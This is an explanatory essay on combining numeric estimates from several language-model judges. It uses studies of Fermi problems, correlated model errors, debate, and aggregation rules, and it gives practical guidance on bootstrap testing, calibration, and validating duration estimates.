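These values of A and B are close to real ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated both from 2.51 million answers that 15 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, gave to 529 Fermi problems from the realFP set. Most models answered each problem about 350 times, in panels of 2 to 30 copies that did not communicate. In four models that they ran again, A was between 4.9 and 7.1 and B between 0.3 and 1.2. They counted any error above 5 OOM as 5 so that a few absurd answers would not dominate the results.

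For the median model, item-level error made up 90.6% of the variance. Panels of thirty copies had a typical error only 1.7% lower than a single copy's, and the best panel's was 5.4% lower. For Llama 3.3 70B, the panel was no better than one copy.

The copies did not influence one another. Once the researchers subtracted the average error for the item and run, the correlation between the errors of two copies in the same panel was almost exactly zero. Real panels also did about as well as simulated panels made by independently sampling the same model's answers.

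The researchers removed any shared direction from the errors by keeping the size of each one and giving it a random sign. Averaging the estimates of thirty judges would then have cut the error by 74% to 79%. The researchers repeated the analysis on 500 Science Olympiad questions and on the 15 container questions that Chuang and colleagues wrote.

| Question set | Item-level share of variance | Error cut by 30 samples, geometric mean | Error cut by 30 samples, median | Error cut with random signs |
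|---|---|---|---|---|
| realFP, 529 items | 90.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 74–79% |
| Science Olympiad, 500 items | 88.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 57–76% |
| Containers, 15 items | 76.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 81–85% |

The median is ahead in some cases and the geometric mean in others, by about one percentage point at most. That difference is much smaller than the gap between either rule and the last column, which was computed for the geometric mean. On data like these, a team gains very little by choosing carefully between the two rules.

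Two months earlier, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analysed ten models on the same 529 problems, with errors capped at 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5. Item-level error accounted for 87% of the squared error, and averaging reduced the typical error by about 6%. A single answer was within one order of magnitude of the truth 31.6% of the time, and the geometric mean of thirty answers 33.4% of the time. At least one of the thirty answers was that close in 57.3% of cases, but averaging can't pick out the good answers, and there is no way to identify them from the numbers alone.

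### Mistakes in the answer key

A mistake in the answer key shifts every judge's log error on that item by the same amount, so it looks like an error the judges share on that item. The measured A therefore includes the key's mistakes. Some of those in RealFP are very large, including a figure of around 10⁹⁰ for the number of a person's ancestors, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

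How much bad entries in the key matter depends on how one looks for them. The November paper flagged 29 of the 529 items because the models agreed closely with one another but differed from the key by at least 1.5 OOM. The researchers could independently check the values for four of these, and the models were right on all four. Removing the 29 items lowered the models' shared error by only 5.3%.

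The September paper dropped the 144 items (27%) on which the ten models' median estimate was more than 3 OOM from the key. On the remaining items, the correlation between different models' errors fell from 0.63 to 0.41, while the item still accounted for 82% of a single model's error variance. This filter also removes items on which the models really did share a very large error, so 0.41 is probably too low. The main result holds under both filters, since the item still accounts for more than four fifths of a model's error variance.

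### The pull towards a million

Part of the shared error depends on the size of the quantity. Each of the 15 models, on average, overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. The switch from overestimating to underestimating typically came at about 2 million.

A typical model's signed error fell by about 0.37 OOM for each additional order of magnitude in the true value. If the model switches from overestimating to underestimating at 2 million, it would answer about 17,000 when the truth is 1,000, and about 430 million when the truth is 10 billion. The human crowds in the earlier section compressed their estimates much less, by about 0.1 OOM per order of magnitude. Errors in the answer key exaggerate the pattern, because an entry that is too high makes the quantity look larger and the estimate look lower by comparison.

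Compression explains only about 17% of the item-level variance, and most of the shared error is specific to the question. Compression may also be weaker in more accurate models. On the Science Olympiad questions, the slope was −0.06 for gpt-oss-20b and roughly zero for Qwen3.6 27B, two of the most accurate models.

Where the pull exists, it counts against using the arithmetic mean for most durations and costs of a few thousand or less, because the pull and the mean both push the answer up. For very large counts, they would partly offset each other. If models' estimates are pulled towards a certain *number* regardless of what it measures, the unit in the prompt matters. For example, 100 hours is 360,000 seconds, which is much nearer the crossover. A team could easily check this by asking its judges for the same durations in two units.

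### Debate, temperature and recalibration

Debate did not reduce the judges' shared error in a test by Fortuna and Bertalanič. Each copy of a model read the other copies' answers and revised its own, twice. In panels of five, the typical spread of the answers fell by 93%, and for 12 of the 15 models at least three of the five copies gave the same number on at least half the items. But the standard deviation of the item-level error was 2.64 OOM both before and after the debate.

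The typical error fell from 2.281 OOM for one copy to 2.251 for the geometric mean of five, and to 2.233 after the debate, a 2.1% reduction overall for fifteen times the computation. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's did at least as well as those that debated. The five final answers agreed almost perfectly, so someone who saw only those answers might well trust them more, though they would have no reason to.

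In the debates, the software misread some answers written in scientific notation, so in 22.5% of the panels a copy saw a number that another judge had not given. Leaving out those panels did not change the results for copies of one model. In debates between different models, the defect affected 32.6% of panels and did change the results, and the researchers draw no conclusion from those debates.

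Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, spread the answers out without making the panels more accurate. In four models, going from 0.4 to 1.0 raised the typical spread from 0.10 to 0.44 OOM but changed the panels' error by less than 1%. Nearly all the extra disagreement was residual, which averaging removed.

Recalibration did a little better. The researchers fitted a straight line from each model's average log estimate to the log of the truth on nine tenths of the items and applied it to the rest. With this correction, a panel of thirty had 4.3% less error than one uncorrected copy, compared with 1.5% less without it. The largest reduction was 12.9%, for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a large upward bias. The line removed the overall bias but left the item-level variance unchanged, because two questions that both get an estimate of 10⁸ receive the same correction,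 even if one estimate is 100 times too high and the other 100 times too low.

Changing how the models reason had mixed results. Giving each judge in a five-model panel a different method, such as comparison with a known quantity or upper and lower bounds, cut the error by 4.6%, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six prompt changes tested. Having the models list their factors and leaving the multiplication to a calculator increased the error by 0.54 OOM and raised the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 from 51.5% to 66.9%. The problem was apparently the models' choice of factors rather than their arithmetic, and a product of several bad factors can be further off than one bad guess.

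Information about the item might reduce the item-level error. In Talebirad and colleagues' experiment, for example, product titles roughly halved the price errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič mention retrieving reference values for each factor as an untested option.

### When more samples do help

On the container questions, combining thirty samples from gpt-oss-20b gave an error 21.7% lower than a single sample's, the largest gain in the study. The model's item-level share on those questions was only 0.19, so the thirty samples counted as 4.5 independent judges. The formula predicts this gain, because averaging can reduce error when a model's estimates scatter widely around a roughly correct centre.

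The same reasoning probably explains why Chuang and colleagues found large gains for weak models, whose samples varied widely, and almost none for GPT-4. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.4, which increases the variation.

Wide scatter alone doesn't make a panel more accurate. Marin 8B's answers to the container questions also scattered widely, and its thirty samples counted as two judges. But the answers were 3.3 orders of magnitude too high on average, and the panel did no better than a single sample.

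It is unclear how far these results apply to the judges teams use today. The November study tested no frontier models, turned off reasoning modes, and limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Its prompts also asked for the final number before a short rationale, so most of the models answered without working anything out first.

That last choice probably matters. In the September paper, two of the 13 models reasoned before answering, regardless of what the prompt asked for. On mathematics and knowledge questions, the correlation between their samples was 0.66, versus 0.81 for the others, and majority vote over thirty samples gained 7.2 and 2.8 percentage points. The other models gained at most 1.0. I therefore expect repeated samples from a strong reasoning model to be worth more than 1.7%, though still far less than independent judges, since even Claude Sonnet 4.5's thirty estimates of one share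 price were all too low.

### Judges from different companies

In the November data, errors were less correlated between different models than between samples from the same model. The correlation was 0.91 for two samples from the same model and 0.59 for two samples from different models. With a correlation of 0.59, fifteen different models would count as about 1.6 independent judges.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than panels made of copies of each one, about four times the typical gain from using five copies of a model instead of one. But no mixture was significantly better than a panel of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. Among mixtures of five models, the error closely followed the members' average accuracy (correlation 0.98) and depended very little on how correlated their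 errors were. In this collection, a team would have done better to find the best model than to assemble a diverse panel.

The September paper reports a larger gain from mixing. Five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had a combined error of 1.45 OOM, compared with 1.80 for the best of them alone. The two papers cap errors at different points and use partly different prompts, but I can't tell whether that explains the whole difference. The November paper covers more models and many more mixtures, so it is safer to plan on its smaller gain.

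Larger and better models don't seem to make more independent mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

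Their third dataset is closer to numeric estimation. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65. Any quirk of the human raters counts as a shared error of the models in that figure, as with the answer key.

Three studies from 2026 measure panels of judges directly:

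- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.
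- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events.

| Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
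| Three models' forecasts (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| 15 open models on Fermi problems (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.6 of 15 |

The models' forecasting errors can be correlated even if the models share no particular misconception, because Spiro's error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, three models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The correlation still correctly describes how little of the error averaging can remove.

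A high effective number doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The small open judges in the table are the most independent, but each was right only 63% of the time. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six frontier ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Majority vote was then right 91.5% of the time, a little better than the six frontier judges but worse than GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok on their own, at 93.3%.

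More sophisticated rules help little when judges share errors. Kohli tried weighting votes by accuracy and a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates. Even with access to the right answers, these rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and that of a panel whose judges err independently.

None of these frontier results concerns durations or costs. Epoch AI's three judges give closely correlated estimates, but mainly because some code changes really do take much longer than others. Calculating the correlation between the judges' *errors* would require true times.

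### Endless guesses by one person

The same limit applies when one person guesses repeatedly. From 2013 to 2015, the Dutch casino chain Holland Casino invited visitors to guess the number of objects in a transparent container, with €100,000 for the closest guess. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed the 1.2 million entries, many from people who entered several times. The guesses were roughly log-normal. The table gives each average's log error in brackets.

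| Year | Objects | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 12,564 | 74,936 (+0.78) | 10,168 (−0.09) |
| 2014 | 23,363 | 104,209 (+0.65) | 15,986 (−0.16) |
| 2015 | 22,186 | 224,278 (+1.00) | 41,278 (+0.27) |

With over 350,000 guesses a year, chance has almost no effect on the geometric mean, so nearly all of its error comes from an error the whole crowd shared. The crowd guessed too high for some containers and too low for others. In 2015 the geometric mean was 86% too high, and about half of the individual guesses were closer to the true value.

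To compare one person with many, van Dolder and van den Assem split each log error into a bias shared by everyone, a bias of that person, and noise. Averaging endless guesses by one person removes only the noise. Averaging different people removes the noise and the personal biases together. Endless guesses by one person are therefore worth

1 + (variance of the noise ÷ variance of the personal biases)

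different people. In the casino data this came to between 1.6 and 2.1. Part of that was learning, since people's later guesses were better. With the guesses in random order it was about 1.5, which means that personal biases varied about twice as much as the noise.

The errors in one person's guesses were less correlated when the person waited between guesses. The correlation was more than 0.8 for two guesses entered at the same moment and about 0.5 for guesses several weeks apart. But even with unlimited delays, one person's guesses were worth no more than guesses from two people. In Astral Codex Ten's Paris-to-Moscow survey, too, a second person's guess helped far more than a second guess by the same person.

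The same calculation works for the Fermi problems. If the models are about equally accurate, the correlations of 0.91 and 0.59 mean that 59% of the error variance is common to all models, 32% is specific to each model's view of the item, and 9% is noise. Averaging endless samples from one model is then as accurate as averaging one sample from each of 1 + 9 ÷ 32, or about 1.3, different models. That is less than the casino's figure for people. Adding one answer from a second model therefore reduces error more than adding a thousand from the first, provided the second is about as accurate.

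Practice can make repeated guesses even less useful. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, showed people a box of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. For untrained people, averaging one person's guesses helped. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, the squared error of a first guess was about one-fifth as large, but each person gave almost the same answer every time and averaging their own guesses no longer helped. Averaging guesses from different people still helped.

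Language models don't follow this pattern neatly. The most accurate of the 15 open models, gpt-oss-20b, also gained the most from repeated sampling on realFP, at 5.4%. Its item-level error was the smallest of the 15, so its residuals made up a larger share of the remaining error.

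## How can a team choose and test a rule for its own judges?

Published comparisons of aggregation rules disagree partly because they tested different judges. A team that has a few dozen items with known answers can compare the rules on its own judges. Several steps before that test can change the result more than the choice between the median and the geometric mean does.

1. Decide which quantity the team needs: a typical value, a total or an expected value. Write it into the prompt, for example as "the time that half of experienced engineers would beat".
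2. Fix the wording of the prompt and ask every judge to answer in the same unit.
3. Check that the software reads the answers correctly.
4. Take the base-10 logarithm of every estimate.
5. Look at how widely the logarithms spread on each item.
6. Pick a rule that estimates the quantity from step 1, and one or two rivals.
7. Score all of them on items with known answers.

Small changes in wording move the estimates. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, the blog post that presents the AgentTime tasks, compared several phrasings over 4,100 fresh sessions. Replacing "complete" with "finish" shifted the predicted times by about 10%. Asking how long a human expert would take, instead of how long the model itself would take, made them three to four times longer.

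For step 3, someone should compare the parsed numbers with the raw text for a random sample of answers. A unit slip usually produces a recognizable error, such as an answer about 60 or 1,000 times higher than the rest of the panel. Brenne and Meske asked for numbers without explanations, which are easy to parse, but letting the model reason first and put the number on a marked last line is probably safer.

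In step 5, if the highest estimate is less than twice the lowest on nearly every item, the rules will give similar results and the team can concentrate on bias. If the estimates for an item fall into two clusters, the judges have probably made different assumptions, and a clearer prompt may help more than any rule.

### Scoring the rules on the same items

The team should choose the metric before it sees any scores, because the best rule can depend on the metric. Average absolute log error suits a typical value. For a budget, the ratio of the predicted total to the true total is more relevant.

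Here is a small example with invented numbers. Three judges estimate eight tasks whose true durations the team knows.

| Task | True hours | Estimates, hours | Log error of median | Log error of geometric mean | Log error of arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | +0.48 | +0.46 | +0.48 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 4, 5 | +0.30 | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| 3 | 3 | 4, 6, 8 | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.30 |
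| 4 | 5 | 5, 8, 10 | +0.20 | +0.17 | +0.19 |
| 5 | 8 | 10, 12, 600 | +0.18 | +0.72 | +1.41 |
| 6 | 12 | 10, 20, 30 | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| 7 | 20 | 16, 25, 30 | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| 8 | 40 | 20, 30, 60 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Average size | | | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The median has the lowest average error, but the geometric mean is closer to the truth on seven of the eight tasks. A *paired bootstrap* shows how far to trust the median's lead:

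1. For each item, subtract one rule's absolute log error from the other's.
2. Draw eight items at random from the eight, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the differences over the drawn items.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and look at the range of the averages.

Task 5 is missing from (7/8)⁸ = 34% of the draws. The geometric mean does better in those draws and the median does better in the rest. The middle 95% of the averages runs from about 0.05 OOM in favour of the geometric mean to 0.18 OOM in favour of the median, so eight tasks are too few to show which rule is better.

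*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, also offers a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two rules' scores on each item. With eight items, there are 256 possible combinations of swaps. In the example, all of them give a gap at least as large as the observed one, so the median's lead is no evidence that it is the better rule.

The 600 in task 5 looks like 10 hours written in minutes. If the team corrects it, the geometric mean's average error falls to 0.20, the arithmetic mean's to 0.21 and the median's only to 0.23. Correcting this one parsing error reverses the order of the rules. If the team corrects such errors by hand in the test but not in daily use, it will choose a rule for cleaner data than it will see in daily use, so the same automatic check should run in both.

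Correcting the bias also reduces error far more here than any change of rule would. The median is 1.6 times too high on average. If the team divides each pooled estimate by the average overshoot on the other seven tasks, the median's average error falls from 0.24 to 0.14.

### Why the bootstrap should resample items

If three judges each answer eight tasks ten times, the team has 240 answers, but they cover only eight tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that treating repeated answers as independent gives the wrong standard error. If the scores of the 30 answers to each task correlate at 0.9, this makes the standard error about five times too small.

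When items come in groups, such as ten pull requests from one project, the bootstrap should draw whole groups. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark, switched from resampling 1,200 pairs of research proposals to resampling the 200 groups that the pairs came from. Its confidence intervals widened by 11% to 27%, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. Miller found a larger effect in a reading test with many questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping.

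Scoring every rule on the same items makes the comparison sensitive, because a hard item hurts all the rules and its difficulty cancels when one rule's error is subtracted from another's. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average of differences, and the ordinary standard error is adequate in a large test. The bootstrap is more useful when the team compares median errors. If the rule includes a fitted correction, the team should refit it in every bootstrap draw.

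The number of items needed depends on s, the standard deviation of the paired differences, and on d, the gap the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% level,

items needed ≈ (2.8 × s ÷ d)².

With s at 0.15 OOM, detecting a gap of 0.1 OOM takes about 18 items, and detecting a gap of 0.02 OOM takes about 440. Among small open models on Fermi problems, the error of the median and the error of the geometric mean differed by about one percentage point. Few teams will have enough labels to detect a gap that small, and they lose little by not knowing which rule is better.

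If a team compares many rules, one may look good by luck, and even six rules make 15 pairs to compare. When Chandrahas corrected for all 36 comparisons among nine models on a knowledge test, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer statistically significant. It is simpler to name one default rule in advance and switch only if another rule clearly beats it.

### What METR's and Anthropic's tests can settle

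METR's finding that its judge was typically within a factor of two to three is based on 34 human estimates from February 2026. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own coding sessions would have taken without AI. A fifth person estimated another eight from the finished code changes alone. The correlation between the logarithms of the judge's estimates and the human ones (the log correlation) was 0.83.

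The small sample leaves the correlation uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.91. The labels are a bigger limitation, because they are estimates by METR's staff and nobody timed the work. METR compares its 0.83 with a figure of 0.67 for human developers, but the developers' estimates were scored against tracked times. If METR's staff were only as accurate as those developers, a correlation of 0.83 with the staff's estimates would be compatible with a correlation anywhere from 0.14 to 0.97 with the true times. The staff were probably more accurate than that, because they made their estimates after seeing the work finished.

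METR suggests several reasons why the judge's figures were mostly higher than the human ones. The judge tended to count a task as done when a user left without complaining, and it judged each session separately, so it missed work that a later session undid. Staff also specialise, so they may be faster than the "experienced software engineer" in the prompt.

The log correlation of 0.83 doesn't reflect any of this, because multiplying every estimate by ten adds 1 to each logarithm and leaves the correlation unchanged. A constant bias is acceptable if a team only needs to rank tasks, but not if it needs estimates in hours. METR concludes that its method can separate time savings of 1x, 10x and 100x, which seems fair given this evidence.

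The 0.67 figure comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which used 1,000 software tickets with tracked completion times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only each ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code.

| Estimator | Log correlation with tracked time | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
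| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten solved examples | 0.48 | 0.39 |

A log correlation of 0.46 is weaker than it may sound. Even after the best possible straight-line correction on the logarithmic scale, such a judge's errors are 89% as large as those from guessing the same typical duration for every ticket. For the developers, the figure is 74%. Every test should include that constant guess as a baseline, and perhaps another simple one. In the AgentTime sessions, for example, transcript length alone had a correlation of 0.91 with how long the agent had run.

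Anthropic also reworded its prompt and compared the answers on 1,800 conversations, finding log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. A team without tracked times can't infer accuracy from this consistency, because the same kind of estimate had a log correlation of only 0.46 with tracked times on the tickets.

An average bias near zero can also hide poor estimates. In *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted its own running time on a set of programming tasks. The predictions averaged 99 minutes and the runs averaged 85, but for a run ten times as long, the prediction was only about 1.7 times as long. The model predicted around an hour and a half for almost everything, which was close to the average. A good validation therefore reports the correlation, the average log error, and the slope of the estimates against the true values.

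### Weighting judges by their confidence

A team could give more weight to judges that say they are sure. For numerical estimates, the natural way to do this is to ask each judge for a range and give narrower ranges more weight. The weights can become extreme. Suppose judge A estimates 100 hours with a range of 80 to 125, and judge B estimates 1,000 hours with a range of 100 to 10,000. Weighting by the inverse square of the range's width on a log scale gives judge A over 100 times the weight of judge B, which is right if the ranges accurately reflect the judges' uncertainty.

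AI judges' ranges mostly don't contain the answer as often as their stated confidence implies. Epstein and colleagues asked small models from 2024 and 2025 for ranges on their Fermi benchmark, FermiEval, and found that the 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the rate barely changed with the confidence level requested: it was 63% when the prompt asked for 90% confidence and 64% when it asked for 99%.

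Stronger models are also overconfident. Averaged over the eight tasks for which Brenne and Meske report coverage rates, GPT-5's 90% ranges contained the truth 74% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 66% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 54%. Averaging the ends of the ranges over all three models gave a range that contained the truth on all eight tasks, compared with five or six for a single model.

Confidence weights only need to rank the answers correctly, which is easier than producing well-calibrated ranges. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers drew 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano on eight classification tasks and weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence. This beat an unweighted vote, and confidence scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. The researchers advise checking the method on the target task first.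 Nobody seems to have shown the same gain for estimates of durations or costs, so equal weights are still the sensible default.

Labelled items offer a more reliable way to get a range than asking the judges. Epstein and colleagues used *conformal prediction*, which measures how far past answers fell outside the stated ranges and widens new ranges to match. A simpler version needs no stated ranges:

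1. Apply the chosen rule to n labelled items and sort the absolute log errors from smallest to largest.
2. For a range with coverage c, take the error in position c × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. Go that far above and below each new pooled estimate on the logarithmic scale.

The range then contains the truth with probability at least c, if the new items resemble the labelled ones. In the invented example, an 80% range uses the largest of the eight errors, 0.48 OOM, which is a factor of 3. A pooled estimate of 10 hours therefore gets a range of 3.3 to 30 hours. A 90% range needs at least 9 labelled items and a 99% range at least 99, so METR's 34 labels would be enough for a 90% range but not a 99% range.

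### How many labels do corrections and weights need?

Correcting a constant bias takes the fewest labels. If the pooled log errors have mean μ and standard deviation s, subtracting the mean error measured on n labeled items removes μ² from the expected squared error and adds s²/n. The correction is expected to help once n exceeds s²/μ². If s is 0.4 orders of magnitude, the correction needs two items when the pooled estimates are too high by a factor of 2, but 18 when they are too high by a factor of 1.25.

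Fitting a straight line also corrects the judges' tendency to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, but it adds about 2s²/n to the expected squared error. With 34 labels, the correction has to reduce the squared error by about 6% to make up for this. A line is worth trying for judges like Anthropic's, whose estimates clearly showed this tendency. When Cognition fitted one, a plain multiplier did almost as well.

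Fitting weights takes more data and brings less benefit. *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) gives a threshold for unbiased forecasters. With m judges and T labelled items, fitted weights beat equal weights on average only if the squared error of equal weights exceeds the best possible by more than a fraction (m − 1)/T. With 34 items, the threshold is 6% for three judges and 12% for five.

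When judges share an error, fitted weights need more items to match equal weights, because no set of weights can reduce that error. For the two judges in the earlier example, with independent errors of 0.4 and 0.6 OOM, equal weights are 17% worse than the best ones, and fitted weights break even at six items. If the judges also share an error of 0.5 OOM, the gap falls to 5% and breaking even takes 19 items. A team would need many more items than this to confirm the gain in a test.

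The same study examined 6,648 groups of three professional forecasters who had predicted US growth for more than 40 of the same periods. On periods not used to fit the weights, plain averaging did best in about half of the groups. Elliott and Liao show that when forecasters are about equally accurate and their errors don't offset one another, the largest gains come from dropping some forecasters and averaging the rest. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, describes one such method, which removes forecasters that do worse than a naive benchmark and then one of any pair whose errors are nearly identical.

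If a team does want weights, a simple method from the review is to make each weight inversely proportional to the judge's past squared error and ignore the correlations between judges, which are hard to estimate. Ruling out negative weights also helps, and a team can move the weights closer to equal when it has few labels.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tested, on current models, weights based on past performance. They scored each model on a fifth of the questions by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right answer, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, then used the scores to weight the models on the rest. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, was as follows:

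| Panel | Equal weights | Weights from past scores | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 86.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Seven models of mixed quality | 83.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Weighting offset most of the harm that weak judges did to the mixed panel, but the weighted panel did no better than Claude alone. A team with enough labels to weight its judges also has enough to find the best one, so it should include that judge alone as a candidate in the test.

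### More samples, more models or better information?

A small pilot can show whether to take more samples from one model or add another model. The team asks each model for five answers to every labelled item and measures how much they scatter. Suppose a model's log errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 OOM and its repeated answers to one item scatter by 0.1. Even unlimited samples would only reduce the error to √(0.16 − 0.01) = 0.387, a 3% gain. Adding one answer from an equally accurate model whose errors correlate with the first model's at 0.6 reduces it to 0.358, an 11% gain. If the scatter were 0.3 instead, more samples would help more. Lowering the temperature to make the answers agree is no substitute for averaging, since it can turn visible scatter into a hidden error that averaging can't remove.

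Better information could help more than either, as product titles did in Talebirad and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't always. In *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, agents did not predict their own running time any better after getting documentation and then a working sandbox, and GPT-5.6 Sol's already high predictions rose further. Anthropic's ten solved examples barely helped either. The team can test extra information as it would test a rule, by running the judges with and without it on the labelled items.

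A team that can time five or ten comparable tasks may learn more about the typical duration than it would from another round of judges. In *OpenEstimate*, a benchmark built on real-world data, estimates from six frontier models were about as informative as five samples from the data.

### What to report beside the pooled number

Readers can't judge a pooled estimate without knowing how it was made. For the invented panel, a useful entry would be: "We estimate 10 hours, the median of single answers from three models (6, 10 and 25 hours). On eight timed tasks, this method was 1.6 times too high on average, and we have not corrected for that. An 80% range is 3.3 to 30 hours."

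The team should report both the judges' estimates and the range from the labelled items, because close agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are accurate. It should also publish the exact prompt, how many answers it discarded or asked for again, and whether the labels are measured times or somebody's estimates. If it tried several rules, it should report all their scores.
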